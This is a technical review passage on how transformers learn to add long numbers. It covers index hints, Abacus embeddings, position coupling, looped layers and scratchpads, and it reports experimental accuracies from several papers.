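| Digit index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The three tens digits (2, 6 and 9) are at positions 1, 5 and 9. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, the tens digits would be at positions 1, 12 and 23, and this growing offset makes addition hard. Their digit index is 2 in both sums. In general, the digit in column $k$ has index $k$, or the $k$-th letter, in all three numbers, however long they are.

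With index hints, the model can find a digit by matching its label. It writes b before the tens digit of the answer, and a head can then find the earlier b's and copy the digits that follow them, 2 and 6, as an induction head does. It doesn't matter which digit came from which number, because 2+6 equals 6+2. The model must also learn that c comes after b, because it has to write the hints in its answer.

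With Abacus embeddings, the model predicts each digit of the answer from the position of the previous one. After it writes the units digit, which has index 1, the next two digits to add have index 2, and the two that determine the carry have index 1. Attention heads therefore have to find tokens with the same index or an index one higher, and neither rule depends on the length of the numbers. The equals sign is not part of a number, so the model must find the first pair of digits in some other way, perhaps by attending to the start of each number.

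### Index hints with FIRE

Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints in 2023. Their models used NoPE and went from 30 digits in training to 45 in testing, according to *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024). Zhou and colleagues, a different team, went further in 2024 by combining hints with the reversed format, random position IDs like those of Ruoss and colleagues, and a relative encoding called FIRE (Functional Interpolation for Relative Position Embeddings). FIRE adds to each attention score the number

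$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\log\big(c\,(i-j)+1\big)}{\log\big(c\max(L,i)+1\big)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a small trained MLP, and $c$ and $L$ are trained positive numbers. The distance $i-j$ is never larger than $i$, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, and $f$ never receives a value outside that range. In exchange, a fixed offset no longer has a fixed value. With $c=1$ and $L$ below 40, the fraction for the previous token is 0.19 at position 40 and 0.12 at position 400.

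The main model had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. For each sum, Zhou and colleagues took consecutive hints from an ordered list of 102 symbols, starting at a random place. The random start lets every hint be trained, although no training sum uses more than 41 of them. A 100-digit sum needs 101 hints, including one for a possible final carry, so the length of the list limits how long the numbers can be.

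With index hints, the best of ten FIRE models scored over 98% on 100-digit sums, while the best models with RoPE, NoPE or KerpleLog (a trained penalty that grows with the logarithm of distance) clearly lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. Without the hints, none of the four encodings generalized, and FIRE and NoPE models did poorly even on the 40-digit sums they had trained on. This is causal evidence that the hints helped, but it doesn't show that they helped by guiding attention to the right digits.

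The ingredients also depend on one another. Random position IDs greatly improved FIRE but made KerpleLog much worse. Training length mattered even more. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer numbers, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits generalized to 25, 45 and 100 digits. The ratio of the length reached to the training length rose from 1.25 for models trained on up to 20 digits to 2.5 for those trained on up to 40.

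### Variation between random seeds

The 98% figure is from the best run. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten reached perfect accuracy at trained lengths and a training loss close to zero. On longer sums, some stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits, while others had fallen to 0% accuracy by 90 digits.

They then trained 15 more models, combining three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data. Accuracy on long sums depended on both, although some initial weights gave high accuracy with nearly every ordering. Accuracy also rose and fell during a single training run. Stronger weight decay made good runs slightly more likely. A model with 268 million parameters was no more reliable, and one with 5 million still reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

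Since all ten models fitted the training data about equally well, the data doesn't determine which rule a model learns for longer numbers. Training loss doesn't show which models generalize, so choosing between them requires testing them on long sums.

Other researchers have had less success with index hints. In *Position Coupling*, a reimplementation failed completely from 70 digits onwards, and one-layer models never learned the task. We would expect the one-layer models to fail if hints work through induction heads, which usually need two layers: one to attach each hint to the digit after it, and one to search for the hint.

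*Number Cookbook* (2024) found that hints could lower accuracy. Its models had about 100 million parameters and trained on numbers of one to eight digits. With the reversed format alone, accuracy was 100% on nine-digit sums and 80% on ten-digit sums. Adding hints lowered these figures to 93% and 6%. The short training range may explain why the hints didn't help, because Zhou and colleagues saw no generalization from ten digits either, but it doesn't explain why the hints made the results worse.

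### Abacus embeddings

Index hints roughly double the length of the answer, and with it the cost of writing it. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, avoided this by moving the label into the embedding. Their method has four steps:

1. Find each run of digits in the text.
2. During training, draw a starting number $\beta$ between 1 and $k$, usually with $k=100$, and use it for every number in the batch.
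3. Give the digits of each number the IDs $\beta$, $\beta+1$, $\beta+2$ and so on, and add the trained vector for each ID to the digit's embedding.
4. At test time, always start at 1.

If $\beta$ is 57, the digits of 821, 763 and 594 all get the IDs 57, 58 and 59. Digits in the same column still share an ID, and the ID still rises by one from each column to the next. The IDs count up from a random start within each number, so training on short numbers also trains the vectors used for long ones. Ruoss and colleagues' random IDs inspired the procedure.

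The same program also labels the digits of the answer as the model writes them, so a model with Abacus embeddings never has to keep track of the column itself. A model with index hints does, and it can lose track by writing the wrong hint.

McLeish and colleagues trained decoders on 20 million reversed sums of up to 20 digits, with every pair of lengths equally common. They did not pad numbers with zeros, so fixed distances between matching digits can't explain the results. They tested the models on longer sums of up to 100 digits, including sums of numbers with different lengths, and averaged exact-match accuracy over three runs. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9%. Models of the same depth that used FIRE or NoPE instead did far worse.

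McLeish and colleagues also tested index hints in their own setup. With 20 training digits, the results were similar to the earlier ones, in which models with hints generalized only a few digits past the trained length. Their test allows a fairer comparison than the two papers' main results do, because the models behind those results differ in size, training data and scoring.

A simpler task tested alignment without carrying. The model receives two binary strings, one of which contains a single 1, and has to write a string as long as the longer one with the 1 in the same place. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100. Abacus embeddings again generalized further than FIRE or NoPE, which supports the idea that they help models match places. But accuracy was lower than on addition, mostly because the models wrote one zero too many or too few.

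### Input injection and looped layers

The best system also used input injection and a looped transformer, and it scored 99.1% on the same range of longer sums and up to 99% on 100-digit sums. Input injection adds the original embeddings, including the digit IDs, to the input of every layer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times instead of using separate weights for each layer.

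| System | Average accuracy on longer sums, up to 100 digits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with Abacus embeddings | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| The same embeddings with input injection and looped layers | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The embeddings therefore account for most of the accuracy, and the architectural changes remove 87% of the remaining errors. McLeish and colleagues report that input injection alone can halve the error. In models that already had input injection, running eight layers twice instead of using 16 separate layers halved the error again. Halving the error twice would leave 1.8%, so these rounded factors don't fully explain the best result.

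Looping also made the models smaller. A model with 16 separate layers had about 122 million parameters, one with eight layers run twice had 64 million, and one with a single layer run 16 times had 12 million. However, the eight-layer model was the most accurate of those with a total depth of 16. Looping also helped without Abacus embeddings. When McLeish and colleagues trained models with FIRE and with NoPE on up to 40 digits, the looped versions generalized best in both cases.

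It isn't clear why these changes help. Input injection may keep the digit IDs from fading as later layers add other information, and looping may encourage a model to repeat one step instead of learning a different step in each layer. McLeish and colleagues tested neither explanation. They followed one looped model's output on a 100-digit sum and found that it settled on the right answer and stayed there when they repeated the layer more times. *Position as Probability* (2025) describes a later, less stable looped model, without position encoding, that added correctly only at a preset number of repetitions.

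### Multiplication and sorting

For multiplication, McLeish and colleagues used looped models with four layers run four times, and eight times as much computation. With Abacus embeddings, the models were nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest they had trained on, while FIRE models had trouble with the largest of these. This improvement is at trained lengths, so it doesn't show that the models can multiply longer numbers.

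There is a possible reason why multiplication is harder to extend, although nobody has tested it. In addition, the digits to combine have the same ID whatever the random start is. In multiplication, the digits in columns $i$ and $j$ contribute to column $i+j-1$ of the product. If their IDs are $u$ and $v$ and the ID of the product digit is $w$, the rule becomes

$$u+v = w+\beta .$$

The random start doesn't cancel, so the model has to work out $\beta$ for each problem as well as learn the rule.

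The sorting task gives each number a letter and asks for the letters in ascending order of the numbers. Training used lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. The table gives exact-match accuracy for standard eight-layer models, in percent:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
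| Both up to 20 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Both up to 30 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but hurt with longer lists. This makes sense because a digit index gives a digit's position within its number, but not the number's position in the list. FIRE supplies the position in the list, and combining the two kept most of the advantages of each. The models still got almost no lists fully right when number length and list length both tripled.

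Looping had mixed effects on sorting. With both encodings and both lengths up to 30, the standard model sorted 4.5% of lists correctly and the looped model 2.6%. But the looped model identified the smallest number in 68.5% of lists, compared with 49.7% for the standard model.

### The highest trained ID

Abacus embeddings are still learned absolute vectors, so an ID that never occurs in training has a useless one, as in Singh and colleagues' APE models. This sets a firm limit. If training numbers have at most $n$ digits, their sums have at most $n+1$, and the highest ID in training is $k+n$. Adding two $m$-digit numbers can require $m+1$ IDs, so the longest sums within reach have

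$$m = k+n-1$$

digits per number. With $n=20$ and $k=101$, this gives 120 digits. Five looped models trained with these settings all scored at least 95% on sums of up to 120 digits, six times the trained length. When McLeish and colleagues lowered $k$ to 75, 50 and 25, the models' reach shrank accordingly, which is causal evidence that the range of trained IDs sets the limit.

Raising $k$ extends the range, but only with enough training. With $n=40$ and $k=175$, the limit is 214 digits, and the models had difficulty using the last few IDs. Those IDs occur only when the random start is near its maximum and the numbers are long, so their vectors receive few updates. McLeish and colleagues expect longer training to solve this. Users still have to choose a maximum length in advance.

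### Number boundaries and digit order

The program that assigns the IDs must find where each number begins, and each digit must be its own token, so models that group several digits into one token would need a different tokenizer. Decimals would also need a different rule, because a digit's place value depends on its distance from the decimal point.

Counting digits from the start of a number gives the correct column only if the units digit comes first. In ordinary order, the 4 in 4567 and the 1 in 128 would both get index 1, although the 4 is in the thousands column and the 1 is in the hundreds column. The program could count the input digits from the right instead, but indexing the answer is harder because a model that writes the leading digit first would need the answer's length before it could give that digit an index.

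Index hints can work with digits in ordinary order if the numbers are padded to equal lengths. Zhou and colleagues' FIRE model worked in this format, but its performance declined beyond 60 digits, which they attribute to carries. The 2026 review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* lists the extra step of reversing the output as one practical drawback of the reversed format.

### Pretrained models

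McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings also improve addition in models that use RoPE, as most open language models do. They trained these models on arithmetic alone, so the result doesn't show how the embeddings would affect ordinary text.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested Abacus-style positions on a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B. They fine-tuned it on sums of up to 20 digits and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with a method that adds features of the whole number's value to its tokens. Exact-match accuracy, in percent, was:

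| Fine-tuning method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Added number features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Abacus-style positions | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Digit positions also help this model, but over a shorter range of lengths. Its exact-match accuracy had already fallen to 34.2% at 24 digits, whereas the small models trained from scratch could add 100-digit numbers. One likely reason is the amount of training data, since Barman and colleagues normally used 50,000 examples in their arithmetic runs and McLeish and colleagues used 20 million. The pretrained model may also still use methods of addition it learned earlier, which ignore the new positions. Accuracy per digit fell less than the exact-match score did, because if errors are independent, a score of 34.2% means that about 96% of the digits were right.

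Barman and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a sign that a model can align digits without having a reliable procedure for adding them. That is true in principle, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model carried incorrectly or used the digit positions only some of the time.

Other attempts to change how a pretrained model handles position have gone worse. In *Number Cookbook*, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on sums of five to eight digits from 38% to 65%. Fine-tuning with reversed numbers and one token per digit lowered it to 20%, and removing RoPE lowered it to 4%. Neither experiment used index hints or Abacus embeddings. Abacus embeddings might be less disruptive than removing RoPE, because they add information without removing the existing encoding, but they would still require the format change that lowered accuracy here.

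### Accuracy without attention maps

The rationale for both methods is that attention heads use the labels to find matching digits, but the evidence for this is indirect. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on induction heads to explain index hints, but examined only their models' answers. McLeish and colleagues measured accuracy and, in the looped model, how the output changed between successive repetitions. No published study appears to have examined the attention heads of a model trained with Abacus embeddings.

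*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) inspected the heads of similar models without digit indices and found that a model could learn five-digit addition with two, three or four heads. With three, each head had its own attention pattern, and removing any of them increased the loss. With two, single heads attended to several pairs of digits at once, and with four, two heads shared the same pattern. A model with digit indices might divide the task among its heads quite differently, so its heads would have to be inspected separately.

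Abacus embeddings would be unusually easy to test because the experimenter sets the position IDs. In a long sum, one could swap the IDs of two digits in the first number without changing the text. If the attention heads match digits by ID, the model should add each of those digits in the other's column, which should change its answer predictably. An unchanged answer would mean that the model finds the digits in some other way.

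## Position coupling

Position coupling gives the same position ID to tokens that correspond to each other, such as the tens digits in a sum. *Position Coupling* proposed the method in 2024, independently of the almost identical Abacus embeddings. It includes more control experiments than the Abacus paper, and a proof that a single attention layer can use the shared IDs to add.

### Always one ID away

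To apply the method to 653+49=702, we pad the second number and the answer with zeros and reverse only the answer, which gives 653+049=2070. We then number the tokens so that digits in the same column share an ID:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ID | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The answer's leading zero has no matching digit in the numbers being added, so it gets the next ID down, 5. The plus and equals signs both get 9 because each stands next to a units digit. The markers at the start and end of the sequence get 0. As with Abacus embeddings, the IDs start at a random number in training and at a fixed one in testing.

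At the equals sign (ID 9), the model must add the units digits 3 and 9 (ID 8). After writing the 2 (ID 8), it must add the tens digits 5 and 4 (ID 7). The digits to add have an ID one lower than the current token's, and the digits that determine the carry have the same ID as the current token. Both rules hold for numbers of any length.

The digits to add are therefore always one coupled ID away. This removes the growing offset that made the single relative heads of Han and colleagues fail. But position coupling uses learned absolute vectors, so the model still has to learn to connect each ID with the one below it. The random starting ID makes this possible because every pair of neighbouring IDs can then occur in a short sum.

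### A hand-built circuit for addition

*Position Coupling* proves that a one-layer, two-head transformer can add very long numbers. The proof sets all the weights by hand and gives each ID $p$ a vector $v_p$ of $P$ numbers, each 1 or −1, that encode the ID in binary. The dot product of $v_p$ with itself is $P$, and with any other ID's vector at most $P-2$. Every token with ID $p$ contains both $v_p$ and $v_{p+1}$.

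One head, which we can call the sum head, finds the next two digits to add. Its query is $v_p$, and the key of a token with ID $r$ is $v_{r+1}$, so the attention score is

$$s = M\, v_p^\top v_{r+1},$$

where $M$ is a scaling factor. The score reaches its maximum, $MP$, when $r=p-1$. The start marker always receives the same maximum score, so the marker and the two digits each get about a third of the attention. The marker's value is 0 and each digit's value is three times the digit, so the average is the sum of the two digits.

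The carry head compares $v_p$ with $v_r$ and therefore attends to tokens with the same ID. These are the two digits $a$ and $b$ of the column just completed, its answer digit $c$ and the start marker. With values of four times each digit, the head outputs $a+b+c$. The MLP subtracts $2c$, which it can do because $c$ is the current token, and obtains $a+b-c$. By the rules of addition,

$$a+b-c = 10\cdot(\text{carry out}) - (\text{carry in}).$$

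The result is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 if it did not. The MLP adds a tenth of this number to the output of the sum head, adds 0.21 to absorb small errors, and outputs the last digit of the whole-number part. For the hundreds digit in the example, this gives $6+0+0.9+0.21=7.11$, so the model writes 7. The whole calculation runs as follows:

| Current token | Its ID | Digits the sum head finds | Digits the carry head finds | $a+b-c$ | Next digit |
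|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 9 | 3, 9 | None | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5, 4 | 3, 9, 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 7 | 6, 0 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | None | 6, 0, 7 | −1 | 0 |

At the final 0, the carry head attends only to that token and the start marker. The marker's attention weight is 1/2 there, compared with 1/3 at the equals sign and 1/4 at the other answer digits. The MLP uses this higher weight as the signal to stop.

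Attention dilution limits the circuit only mildly, because the score gap needed to keep it small grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. A wrong token scores at least $2M$ below a correct one, so it gets at most $e^{-2M}$ of the correct token's weight. With $M=\tfrac12\ln N+3$ for a sequence of $N$ tokens, all the wrong tokens together get at most $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of one correct token's weight.

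The limit on the number of digits comes from the supply of IDs. A vector of $P$ signs can represent $2^P$ different IDs, and a sum of two $\ell$-digit numbers uses $\ell+2$ of them. The construction needs $d=2P+17$ coordinates per token, so it can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2\rfloor}-2$$

digits. Two more coordinates double the number of IDs, which makes the limit exponential in $d$. With 37 coordinates it is 1,022 digits, and with 512, the size of most of the one-layer models in the experiments, it is about $10^{74}$. No training run could cover that many IDs, so the theorem shows only that the size of the vectors is not what limits such models in practice.

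A second proof shows that a one-layer model without position information (NoPE) can't do this, because it can't detect the order of earlier tokens. It predicts the same first answer digit for 12+34 and 21+43, although the correct digits differ. Its exact-match accuracy can't exceed 6.2% for three-digit sums and 0.13% for five-digit sums.

### What the trained heads attend to

The researchers also trained a model with one layer and two heads on sums of up to five digits, and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the next two digits to add, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry, much as in the construction.

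Because the model has only one layer, this is good evidence that ordinary training can produce heads that find digits by ID. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit. The maps don't show whether the MLP computes $a+b-c$, and the researchers did not ablate either head or change its attention. They also used numbers only one digit longer than those in training, and did not show maps for the larger models they tested on 200 digits.

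### From 30 digits to 200

The main experiments used one-layer models with four heads. The researchers ran each setting eight times and counted a length as solved if the median exact-match accuracy was above 95%:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The last two rows stop at 200 because the models had only enough IDs for 200-digit numbers. At that length, 95% accuracy means about one wrong digit in 4,000, if errors are independent. Medians are a stricter test than the best-of-ten result that Zhou and colleagues reported for index hints.

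However, the researchers kept the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on 200-digit validation sums, so they used long sums to select models, though not to train them. The ratio of tested to trained length also shrinks for longer numbers. In a separate experiment with enough position IDs for 500 digits, training on up to 40 or 80 digits was insufficient, while training on up to 160 gave strong results.

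### Trained positions without alignment

Position coupling trains all the position vectors by starting the IDs at a random value, and it aligns the digits through shared IDs. Random-start APE also trains all the vectors but numbers the tokens consecutively, which separates the two effects. It did not generalize well to longer sums, even in six-layer models, and neither did NoPE. Training the later position vectors is therefore not enough for addition, and the success of position coupling depends on how it assigns the IDs.

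As in the copying experiments of Huang and colleagues, the random start never placed very distant IDs in the same training input. The control therefore can't show whether random-start APE failed because such pairs were new or because the heads never learned to adjust their offset to the length. In either case, the difficulty arises because the offset grows with length.

A test with RoPE supports the same conclusion. Twelve-layer models with ordinary RoPE failed immediately beyond the 40 digits they trained on. When the researchers computed the rotations from coupled IDs instead, the models generalized much better, up to 100 digits. The researchers also multiplied the rotation angles by a random integer from 1 to 5 during training, so the coupled IDs may not account for all of the gain.

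The researchers reimplemented index hints, combining them with either NoPE or random-start APE. This did better than either one alone but reached only 50 digits. The best models of Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with FIRE instead.

### Depth, padding and digit order

Models with one to five layers performed about equally well, but six-layer models did slightly worse at long lengths. The best six-layer runs were still nearly perfect at 200 digits, so the deeper models can handle that length, but less reliably. The researchers suspect that deeper models learn shortcuts that work only at trained lengths, but they did not test this.

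The input format also matters. One-layer models generalized almost perfectly only with zero-padding and either the answer or all the numbers reversed. With no reversal, their accuracy fell slightly even at trained lengths. Six-layer models performed better than one-layer models when the numbers lacked padding or reversal.

The construction may explain why a small model needs padding. With padding, the sum head always splits its attention among two digits and the start marker, so it multiplies each digit by three. If one number is shorter and has no padding, some columns contain a single digit, which gets half the attention and counts as 1.5 times its value. A model would need an extra step to correct this. This explanation is an inference from the hand-set weights, since the researchers did not examine models trained without padding.

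Digit order may also help explain why simplified coupled IDs did so poorly in Shintani's experiments, since those models wrote their answers in ordinary order.

Even in the best format, position coupling requires someone to choose the highest ID before training, as with Abacus embeddings. Someone also has to know which tokens correspond and write a program that labels them. The addition results therefore show that a model can learn to add and carry at any tested length once a program has aligned the digits, but not that it can discover the alignment itself. In ordinary text, the correspondence between tokens is usually unknown.

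### Copying, reversal and multiplication

Copying and reversal only require matching each output token to the input token it repeats, so the two tokens share an ID. In copying, the equals sign gets the ID just below that of the first input token, so the next token to write always has an ID one higher than the current token's. In reversal, the equals sign gets the ID just above that of the last input token, and the next token's ID is always one lower.

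One-layer models with coupled position IDs were trained on strings of up to 40 digits and were nearly perfect at both tasks on strings of up to 300 digits. Six-layer models with NoPE or random-start APE failed as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The strings could contain repeated digits, which had prevented the models of Huang and colleagues from copying by content. Coupled IDs remove this difficulty because the model no longer has to identify a token by its neighbours.

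For multiplication, the researchers fixed the second number at two digits. If $a_k$ is the digit of the long number in column $k$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the units and tens digits of the short one, the product's digit in column $k$ depends on

$$a_k b_1 + a_{k-1} b_2 + \text{carry}.$$

The digits needed from the long number stay within a few position IDs of the current column, but the two digits of the short number do not, so the model has to find them separately and use them in every column. One-layer models failed even at trained lengths. Deeper models trained on long numbers of up to 40 digits generalized to 90 digits.

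The researchers prove that two layers with ten heads are enough for exponentially long numbers. In their construction, heads in the first layer identify the two digits of the short number, and heads in the second layer copy them along with the relevant digits of the long one. They believe two layers are also necessary, based on the failure of the one-layer models rather than a proof.

Tokens can also have more than one ID. In a task based on Minesweeper, each cell in a grid had a row ID and a column ID, and the model had to count the mines around each cell. Models trained on boards 5 to 9 cells wide were more than 98% accurate on boards 12 cells wide and near 90% accurate on boards 14 cells wide. They reached this accuracy only when rows and columns shared one table of position vectors. With separate tables, models generalized only to a width of 10, and the researchers could not explain the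 difference.

### Shared vectors for pairs of tokens

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* applies a similar principle to pairs of tokens. Pairs with the same role in a task share one trained vector, which the model adds to the key. For addition, this gives an ordinary relative encoding. For multiplication, all digits of the short number share one encoding, because each must combine with every digit of the long number.

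The addition models trained on numbers of up to five digits and generalized to 50 digits. The multiplication models trained on three-digit by five-digit products and generalized to three-digit by 20-digit ones. As in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, padding to a fixed length meant the models never had to track a growing offset.

The comparison with shifted training data is more informative. Appending zeros to the training numbers helped models with APE, but they still did much worse than models with the relative encoding. For a simplified problem and a one-layer transformer without the softmax, the researchers also prove that gradient descent leads to length generalization with the relative encoding, but not with the shifted data. Unlike the construction for position coupling, this proof is about what training finds, though in a much simpler model.

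Their models wrote all the answer digits at once, so they could not read a carry from the previous answer digit. Adding more short sums with long chains of carries to the training data improved accuracy on long numbers, so alignment was not the only obstacle in this setup.

### Adding many numbers

Shared column IDs are not enough when the quantity of numbers to add can also grow, because each answer digit then depends on more and more input digits. In a follow-up by the same group, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, added a scratchpad, a sequence of intermediate steps that the model writes before the answer. For 57+48+96, the scratchpad contains the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each padded and reversed:

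057+048+096=000>750>501>102

Each new running total depends only on the previous total and one more number. Every token has a column ID and a second ID that links each number to a running total. The model can use the second ID to choose the next number and the column ID to align the digits.

Models with position coupling and a scratchpad were trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Their median accuracy stayed at or above 90% on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. NoPE and FIRE models with the same scratchpad failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each. This is causal evidence that the position scheme mattered in addition to the scratchpad.

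The drawback is a much longer output. When adding 30 numbers of 30 digits each, the model has to write 31 running totals of 32 digits each, or 992 digits, to get one 32-digit answer.

Cho and colleagues extended the method to multiplication with three IDs per token. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits. They also tested parity, for which random position IDs had hardly helped. Their scratchpad records whether the number of ones so far is odd, so each step needs only the previous result and one new input bit. Models with coupled IDs were nearly perfect up to 100 bits, while models using NoPE or FIRE with the same scratchpad generalized well only up to 35 bits.

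### The number of relevant tokens

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for combining scratchpads with coupled IDs. The paper proves that an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions. The number of earlier tokens each prediction depends on must be small and not grow with the input, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of each other.

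Addition with a reversed answer meets the condition on the number of tokens, since each digit of the answer depends on at most five tokens. It violates the condition on distance, because matching digits move further apart as the numbers get longer. Golowich and colleagues prove that with position coupling, only the position IDs of the relevant tokens have to be close together, not the tokens themselves. For addition, the five tokens share just two neighbouring IDs.

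The theorem doesn't cover addition directly. It assumes that only the tokens relevant to the current prediction share IDs, but in a sum the digits within each of the other columns also share an ID. It also treats the irrelevant tokens as random and lets the model attend to whole sets of tokens at once, which a real attention head can't do.

The paper's experiments support the idea that the number of relevant tokens matters. In one task, a model must find the parity of a few marked bits in a longer sequence. Models trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens with up to eight marked bits were nearly perfect at lengths up to 500. When the test sequences had more marked bits than any training sequence, accuracy fell quickly, even at lengths seen in training.

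The evidence from ordinary text is more limited. Golowich and colleagues trained a language model on 64-token passages and found that, on 128-token passages, it predicted the next word better when it could use tokens from before the most recent 64. Keeping only five of those earlier tokens helped about as much as keeping them all. But the researchers chose the five for their influence on that same prediction, so the result doesn't show that a model could identify them in advance.

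### Models that predict their own IDs

Ordinary position coupling requires a program that can determine each output token's position ID before the model writes the token. For addition problems, the program can count down from the equals sign. In other tasks, the correct ID depends on the input. For example, if a model has to follow a chain of variable assignments and write each variable it reaches, supplying the ID of the next relevant assignment would give away part of the answer.

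Golowich and colleagues therefore propose Predictive Position Coupling, in which a second output layer predicts the coupled ID of the next token. The model then receives its predicted token and ID as input for the next step. They count an answer as correct only if every token and ID is right.

On chains of two to five assignments, the method generalized well to inputs up to three times the trained length. Replacing the coupled IDs with RoPE and random gaps between position IDs, or removing the written steps, greatly reduced accuracy on long inputs. The first change also switches the encoding from learned vectors to RoPE, so it isolates the effect of shared IDs less cleanly than random-start APE does for addition.

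They also varied the scratchpad for parity. Models that wrote every intermediate result generalized further than models that wrote only every second, third or fourth one, even though their longer outputs left more room for mistakes. This fits the theory, because skipping steps makes each prediction depend on more input bits.

Predictive Position Coupling removes the need to know the output IDs at test time, but a person still has to design them by deciding which tokens correspond. *Position as Probability* points out that the training data must contain the correct ID for every token the model learns to write. The model learns from these IDs to apply the same correspondence to new inputs.
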